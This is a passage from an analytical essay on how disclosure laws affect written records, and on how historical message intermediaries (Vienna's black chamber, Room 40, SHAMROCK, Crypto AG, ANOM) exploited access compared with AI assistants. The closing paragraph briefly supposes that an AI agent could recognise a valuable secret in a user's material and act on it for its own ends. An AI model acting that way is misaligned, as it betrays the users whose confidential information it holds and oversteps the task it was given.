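Freedom of information laws let the public request government records. Critics say officials respond by creating fewer records. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law, argues in his memoirs that people watch what they put in writing and make decisions by talking instead.

*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London's Constitution Unit, found little firm evidence for this claim. The study relied heavily on interviews with officials. Some officials had become more careful, but the law's effect was hard to separate from that of leaks, email and a more informal style of government. Officials also had reason to fear that they would be unable to justify a decision later without a record of it. The unit's work on English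 local government reached broadly similar conclusions.

The timing of the Butler case supports their caution. The public could not use the British law until January 2005, six months after Butler reported and almost two years after the invasion of Iraq. Blair's circle may have anticipated the law, which also covers older records, but requests under it cannot have caused the informality that Butler described.

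Interviews may miss a real effect, however, because a decision not to write something leaves no document and is embarrassing to admit. Suppose one official in twenty avoids writing because of the law, and half of those would say so. Each interview has a 2.5 percent chance of producing an admission, and a study with 50 interviews has a 28 percent chance of getting none. The effect could also occur mainly among the few people who handle the most sensitive decisions.

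Several former senior officials disagree with the Constitution Unit. Former heads of the British civil service told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the law was discouraging officials from writing things down, though the committee could not conclude this with any certainty. In *Learning from Failure* (2015), Peter Shergold, who once led Australia's public service, argued that disclosure law was discouraging frank written advice and that policy advice should stay confidential. These are informed opinions, but senior officials also benefit from confidentiality.

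The Covid inquiry produced more direct evidence. In messages shown at its Scottish hearings in 2024, a senior civil servant reminded colleagues that their WhatsApp chat could be released under freedom of information law and pointed them to the button that clears it. This shows that the law led at least one official to encourage deletion, but not how common this was. The group had still written the messages, and an assistant could have read them before anyone deleted them.

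The best-measured case is still the change in how the Federal Reserve's rate-setters spoke once they knew their transcripts would become public. But most officials face a much smaller chance of disclosure, because someone has to request a particular note and the law usually exempts some sensitive material.

The evidence therefore suggests that disclosure laws lead officials to keep some sensitive discussion out of writing, but not that officials have stopped keeping records. Motives vary in the documented cases. Google feared lawsuits, the Commission's checklist concerned leaks, and Reynolds could not remember his reason. Repealing a disclosure law would remove only one motive for keeping things out of writing.

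### What silence costs

A decision usually has to reach people who were not present when it was made. If a minister explains a new customs procedure to 500 officials one at a time, at ten minutes each, she needs about 83 hours. She can ask others to pass it on, but then errors accumulate. Suppose an order with six details is retold four times, and each detail has a 98 percent chance of surviving each retelling. The chance that all six arrive intact is 0.98^24, or about 62 percent. A written order avoids this loss, and people can check it when they disagree about what it requires.

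Memories also diverge when people have reasons to remember differently. This is one reason the other side in a negotiation may insist on a written agreement. In October 1956, British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, to plan the attack on Egypt that began the Suez war. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted no written record, but the Israelis wanted a commitment that Britain could not later deny. A British official signed a typed agreement. Eden had his copy destroyed and sent officials back to Paris to have the others destroyed, but the Israeli copy survived.

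Keeping discussions out of writing can also make decisions worse. Butler was concerned that ministers outside Blair's small circle could not contribute properly, and they would have found it easier to challenge a paper they had read in advance than a spoken briefing. An institution also loses unwritten reasoning when the few people who know it leave.

The drawbacks of keeping things out of writing grow with the number of people who must act. Two people can keep a single number to themselves for months. A military operation, a vaccine purchase or a training run for a large model involves hundreds of instructions, and the people who carry them out need most of them in writing. Relying on speech alone therefore protects a reason or a limit much better than it protects a whole plan.

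### The minister's limit, from preparation to signature

The minister's negotiating limit should be one of the easiest secrets to keep off paper. In the earlier example, her aide pasted in a briefing note that contained it. Suppose instead that she decides on 8 percent herself and forbids everyone to write the figure down as her limit. Her ministry still has to prepare for the talks, and each stage produces documents:

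| Stage | What somebody writes | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Economists estimate what each tariff would cost the steelworks | Exports stop being profitable above 8 percent |
| Approval | The finance ministry asks for a Cabinet decision on any tariff above 9 percent | Her limit is probably no higher than 9 |
| Briefing | Negotiators receive authority to accept up to 6 percent, and must call her about anything higher | She expects to control the last concessions herself |
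| Execution | Lawyers draft a clause at 7 percent, with her approval | Her limit is at least 7 |
| Signature | Both governments publish the agreement | The final tariff, when the limit no longer matters |

Suppose nobody has written down the limit, and a rival's agent starts with eight equally likely candidates, the whole numbers from 5 to 12. Any guess has a 12.5 percent chance of being right. The finance ministry's letter rules out 10, 11 and 12, and the draft clause rules out 5 and 6, which leaves three candidates and raises the chance to 33 percent. If the economists' estimate makes 8 twice as likely as either 7 or 9, the chance that the limit is 8 rises to 50 percent.

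To infer the minister's limit, the agent needs access to several teams' files, and some of the most useful documents may appear too late. The draft clause, for example, exists only once the talks have reached 7 percent. A rival who had read the figure in a briefing note in March could have planned the whole negotiation around 8 percent. Keeping the figure out of writing therefore protects the minister, even though an agent might still infer her limit.

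A minister who lowers her limit from 8 percent to 7 late, in the car, leaves fewer traces of the change. But if her negotiators in Geneva already have permission to settle at 8, she has to reach them before they settle. A phone call can leave no text, but if she sends a message, an assistant on either phone can read the new limit. She can avoid this by going to the final session and making the last decision there herself. That works for one figure, but she could not personally settle every part of a long trade agreement.

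### Whether assistants will push more talk off the record

No study has measured whether officials write less because assistants can read their records, but there are reasons to expect it. Some lawyers already remove AI notetakers from meetings, and a minister who knows that any colleague's assistant might summarize her email has a new reason to telephone instead of writing. Google's experience suggests that an organization can teach thousands of people to write more carefully when it thinks the risk is serious.

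Assistants also give officials a reason to write more down. An assistant can't use what nobody has recorded, so an official who wants a good draft has to supply the background. If most colleagues let assistants handle routine work, those who keep everything in conversation will have to do more of that work themselves. Total records will probably increase, while people take more care to keep a few facts out of writing. Suppose r rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for a ministry's ordinary secrets but falls from 0.4 to 0.2 for its most valuable ones. A survey of all its files would show assistants learning more, even though the most valuable secrets had become harder to find.

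People who avoid official systems may still write things down elsewhere. The DoD Office of Inspector General, in its investigation of Hegseth's chat, treated the use of unapproved apps as a department-wide problem, and its companion report (2025) reviews seven earlier reports from 2021 to 2024. In one of those earlier cases, Air Force personnel in Romania who tracked weapons deliveries to Ukraine sent sensitive information over public networks from personal devices to do their jobs, not to hide from investigators. The office attributed this to the Air Force's failure to give them proper classification guidance or the equipment to use approved systems.

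Assistants in official systems could produce the same shift. If the minister texts her negotiator from her own phone instead of emailing him, because the ministry's assistant reads email, the ministry will have fewer records of her limit. But if either of them has connected an assistant to a personal phone, that assistant may be able to read the texts.

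## What earlier communications intermediaries gained from their position

People kept secrets out of letters and telegrams long before assistants existed, because whoever carried a message might also read it. Postal services, telegraph companies and makers of code machines had access to other people's messages in bulk, as the provider of an assistant does today. Their history gives some evidence of how useful such access is, but it is skewed because the public knows only about operations that somebody exposed, and accounts of their success often come from the people who ran them.

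### The post and the telegraph

A black chamber was an office that secretly opened letters, copied them and sent them on. History Today's *The Black Chamber* describes six clerks doing this at night behind a Paris post office in the late 18th century. The best-known chamber was in Vienna. Emperor Charles VI set it up in 1714 with three employees, according to *And a Lurking League of Letter Openers* (Busse, 2017). It opened diplomatic letters at first, and by 1726 it was opening domestic mail too.

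The chamber had access to foreign embassies' letters because the embassies relied on the imperial post. According to Spyscape's *Spy Secrets*, its clerks received incoming letters by 7 a.m. and returned them to the post office with forged seals by 10. Popular histories usually put the total at about a hundred letters a day. The chamber also had stations at border crossings and elsewhere in the Holy Roman Empire. Busse notes that even some letters between parts of Russia passed through the empire.

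Austria could therefore read an ambassador's instructions before he sat down to negotiate, much as a rival might now want to read the minister's tariff limit. It also sold some of the intelligence it gathered. The Congress of Vienna, where the European powers redrew borders after Napoleon, was a major event for the chamber. Many details are uncertain because later histories rely partly on a former employee's memoirs, which bombing destroyed in 1945.

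Britain gained a similar position in the First World War by cutting off Germany's alternatives. On the first day of the war, it cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph link, so German messages had to go through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram*. The National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram* puts the number of cables cut at five. The plan dated from 1911 and was meant to force Germany onto wireless or other routes where Britain could intercept its messages, according to Cox's *Zimmerman Telegram* (2016).

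The United States, then neutral, let Germany send diplomatic messages over American lines in return for a promise that they contained only routine instructions. On 16 January 1917, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used these lines to propose an alliance to Mexico in case America entered the war. According to *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram*, Zimmermann's office gave the coded telegram to the American ambassador in Berlin, who wired it to Copenhagen. It then went through London to the German embassy in Washington, and reached Mexico City by 19 January.

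The American ambassador in Berlin did not know what the Zimmermann telegram said, or that British intelligence was tapping the American line. Together with German submarine attacks, the telegram helped bring the United States into the war in April 1917. Room 40, the British codebreaking office that read it, had begun with a handful of recruits. It is usually credited with reading about 15,000 German messages during the war, but no other message had a comparable political effect.

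### Telegrams, code machines and phones

In August 1945, the US Army asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying it with international telegrams, as they had under wartime censorship. The companies' lawyers advised against it, but the executives agreed on condition that the attorney general protect them. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of a Senate investigation in the 1970s, describes how the arrangement, called SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA in 1952 and continued until May 1975. Two of the companies supplied virtually all their international traffic, and in the program's last two or three years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

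The companies received no payment, and very few of their employees knew about the arrangement. In 1968, a vice president of Western Union International discovered a microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. The courier who collected the film said he came from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The NSA originally wanted the coded telegrams of foreign targets, but by the end it no longer considered SHAMROCK a valuable source of foreign intelligence.

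Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encode their messages. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of the machines so that they could easily read the encoded messages. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) revealed this from the CIA's internal history, which the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF had obtained. It reports sales to more than 120 countries, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, says over sixty.

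Crypto's customers trusted its machines to encrypt their messages but did not give the company the messages themselves. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's story, explains that the NSA still had to intercept the traffic, which could be difficult. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. That figure does not take into account the messages it could not decode.

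American spies used the access to monitor Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and to give Britain intelligence about Argentina's military in the Falklands War of 1982. Swiss intelligence learned from autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto and that it exported machines with weak encryption, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by a Swiss parliamentary committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation. Swiss intelligence then collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the codes itself. Swissinfo reports that this also helped Switzerland, especially in a hostage dispute with Libya.

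ANOM was an encrypted phone service for criminals that the FBI secretly ran from 2018 until June 2021. Customers bought the phones through dealers they trusted, and the app copied every message for the police. About 12,000 phones in more than 100 countries produced some 27 million messages, and agencies from more than a dozen countries used the messages. The agencies reported making over 800 arrests, seizing more than 30 tons of drugs and averting over a hundred threats to life. For legal reasons, the FBI did not read messages from phones in the United States, but Australian police checked those messages for threats to life.

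ANOM carried far less traffic than a telegraph company, but nearly all its users were people the police wanted to investigate. SHAMROCK took in telegrams from anyone who sent one abroad, and most of those telegrams were useless to the NSA. So bulk access seems most useful when an intermediary serves a small group with valuable secrets. In this respect, a consumer chatbot is more like SHAMROCK, while an assistant that serves only a foreign ministry or an AI laboratory is more like ANOM.

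### Rivals who stayed away

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines because they suspected the company's ties to the West, so the operation had no direct access to America's two main adversaries. According to Miller, American spies still learned a great deal from other countries' messages about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. Similarly, a firm that bans AI assistants can still lose a secret through a partner that uses one.

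In Austria, the Rothschild bank had its own couriers. According to Busse, Metternich, who led Austrian foreign policy for decades and relied heavily on opened letters, tried to win back customers like the bank by making the government's post better than the private services. By contrast, the police enlarged ANOM by removing a competitor, the phone service Sky. After they dismantled Sky in March 2021, ANOM's active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000.

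Cutting cables, improving the post and closing a competitor all made the monitored channel the best one available. People can easily avoid a channel they distrust when another is nearly as fast and cheap. Germany had no such alternative for reaching Mexico in 1917, and it used an American channel even though the message concerned war with America.

### Too few readers

Vienna's clerks could not open everything, so they usually worked from lists of people and places to watch. Busse describes four batches of letters a day, with up to four people copying a single letter. The volume of work sometimes led to breakdowns. The chamber also had trouble recruiting, since a typical employee knew several languages.

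The NSA had a similar problem in SHAMROCK's early years, when telegrams arrived on microfilm and paper tape. Several witnesses told the Church Committee that the volume would probably have prevented the agency from selecting telegrams by content. From 1964, after one company had switched to magnetic tape, the NSA could sort that company's telegrams electronically. It could then pick out messages from people on its watch lists, which other agencies helped compile.

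Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 Americans appeared on the watch list for civil disturbances, among them people active in civil rights and antiwar groups. The agencies wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests. The watch lists yielded about 2,000 reports from SHAMROCK and other intercepted traffic, but the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control. Because sorting had become easier, the agencies had extended surveillance to people who might not have justified a clerk's time.

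An NSA official told the committee's investigator that nobody actually looked at ordinary Americans' telegrams. "We're too busy just keeping up with the real stuff," he said, as Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*. The watch lists show that this was not entirely true, but a shortage of readers probably protected most senders.

That protection has become much weaker. If a person needs one minute per telegram, reading 150,000 takes 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time for a month. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for using Clio to analyze conversations, a language model could process the same number of telegrams for about $73.

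### Using a secret without revealing the source

Britain waited more than five weeks before giving the Zimmermann telegram to the American government. Publishing it could have revealed to Germany that Britain had broken its code, and to the Americans that Britain was tapping their line. British codebreakers shared the telegram only after finding a way to protect their source, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Zimmermann Telegram and the U.S. Entry Into World War I*. They obtained a second copy in Mexico City, where it had arrived by ordinary commercial telegraph, so Britain could attribute the discovery to that copy.

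The cover story worked. German investigators blamed treason and concluded that nobody had broken the code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Zimmermann confirmed in a speech on 29 March that the telegram was genuine.

An intermediary in this position has to weigh one use of a secret against everything it might read later. Let V be the expected value of all future reading, and let e be the chance that using a secret will expose the operation and end it. The secret is worth using only if its gain g satisfies

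g > e × V

If V is 100 and e is 0.2, the intermediary should use a secret only if it is worth more than 20. When an operation is about to end, V falls to nearly zero and almost any secret becomes worth using. For example, the police arrested hundreds of ANOM users at once in June 2021, just as a court order that allowed them to collect the messages was expiring.

Secrecy also limited what other officials could do with intercepted messages. The NSA restricted its watch-list reports so tightly that its director, Lew Allen, thought their value "was significantly diminished". Many carried no serial number and no mention of the NSA, and officials could use them only as background.

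After a bomb in a West Berlin disco killed three people in April 1986, President Reagan said in a televised speech that Libya's mission in East Berlin had reported the attack's success to Tripoli. Miller lists Reagan among the officials whose careless statements alerted foreign targets to the weakness of Crypto's machines. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know that his products were rigged, and the publicity damaged the company. The German partners left soon afterwards because they feared exposure, but the CIA continued until 2018.

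### Warnings that came too late or said too little

Reagan's speech also revealed that the Libyan mission had told Tripoli the day before that the attack would take place in the morning. The United States therefore had a warning, but it did not reach the people in the disco in time. An accurate intercepted message can still arrive too late, or contain too little about the target, for anyone to act on it.

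The Argentine case may show a different problem. Although Argentina used Crypto's machines, its invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 surprised the British government, and an official inquiry concluded that the government could not have foreseen an invasion on that date. Argentina's military rulers seem to have made the final decision late and within a small group, and such decisions can leave few records, as the previous section described. Once the war began, orders had to go to ships and troops, which gave interceptors more to read.

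Partial access can also mislead. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) reproduces an early British reading of the telegram, with gaps and question marks. In that reading, Germany would try to keep America neutral and would propose an alliance if it "should (succeed in doing so)". In the full telegram, Germany wanted the alliance only if America did not stay neutral. A transcript that omits a "not" can similarly reverse what a banker said about a price.

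Metternich greatly expanded the lists of people whose letters the chamber opened, but revolution still drove him from office in March 1848. The opening of letters was one of the public's complaints, and the chamber closed three weeks after he resigned. The practice resumed on a smaller scale in the 1850s.

Bulk access still had value. The Zimmermann telegram helped change the course of a war, and ANOM led to hundreds of arrests. But the intermediaries in these cases gained only a few large advantages, and they held a mass of other material that they could not read, could not safely use or could not understand in time. Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise explains part of this, and the consequences of exposure explain much of the rest.

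### Assistants compared with carriers

Assistants share some of these limits and escape others:

| | Earlier intermediaries | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for reading | Espionage or police work, hidden from the users | The service itself, with the users' knowledge |
| Material within reach | Messages that somebody sent | Sent messages, and also drafts, notes and files |
| Cost of sorting | Clerks' time, later computers that matched names | Cents for thousands of messages, sorted by meaning |
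| Where the contents end up | One office or a few cooperating agencies | Separate sessions, and whatever the provider stores |
| What the reader can do | Copy, delay or pass on a message | Also draft replies, advise the user and use tools |

A post office can deliver a letter without opening it, so a government could close its black chamber and leave the post running, as Austria did in 1848. An assistant has to read a merger plan to summarize it, so a ban on reading would end the service. People who distrusted the post could also write in code, but a user who wants an assistant's help has to give it readable text.

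Assistants can also gain access to a secret before anyone sends it. Britain could learn of Zimmermann's proposal only after he had sent it, but an assistant with access to the German foreign ministry's files could have found a draft. An assistant that helps someone draft a briefing note containing the minister's limit sees that limit even if the note is shared only on paper and no carrier sees it.

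The comparison with AI assistants is weakest on who learns what. In Vienna's black chamber, the clerk who copied a letter worked for the emperor, and the copies went to one central office, so p, the pooling fraction, was close to 1 by design. An assistant's sessions are separate by default, so the modern equivalent of the black chamber is the provider that stores the conversations, or a court or government that obtains them, rather than the model.

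Knowing that an assistant reads their files may protect users less than it seems. Diplomats in Vienna often knew that Austria opened their letters. In an often-repeated story, the British ambassador complained that he had received copies instead of the originals, and Chancellor Kaunitz replied, "How clumsy these people are!" Embassies kept using the post, though diplomats who knew their letters were opened could choose what to put in them. Users of an assistant can also choose what to share, but they may not know how long the provider keeps their files or who else can obtain them.

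A provider also has more to lose from misusing a secret than a spy agency does. Suppose exposure would cost it $100 billion in lost business, and using one customer's secret carries a 1 percent chance of exposure. By the earlier inequality, using the secret makes sense only if it is worth more than $1 billion to the provider, and very few merger prices would be worth that much to know. But this loss would not fall on a thief who steals the conversations or a government that orders the provider to hand them over.

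Rival governments most worth spying on can still run a model on their own isolated networks if they distrust foreign providers, as the Soviet Union used its own codes instead of Crypto's machines. This is harder for smaller states and ordinary companies, which may have no domestic model as good as the foreign ones. They resemble the countries that bought from Crypto because they could not easily build secure machines themselves.

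The historical cases provide little evidence about whether an AI system could exploit secrets for its own ends. Every gain described here required people with a purpose of their own, such as the ministers who decided when to release the telegram. Unlike a telegraph cable, an AI agent might recognize a valuable message and act on it while carrying out a user's task, without a central office to collect the secret or an analyst to choose how to use it.
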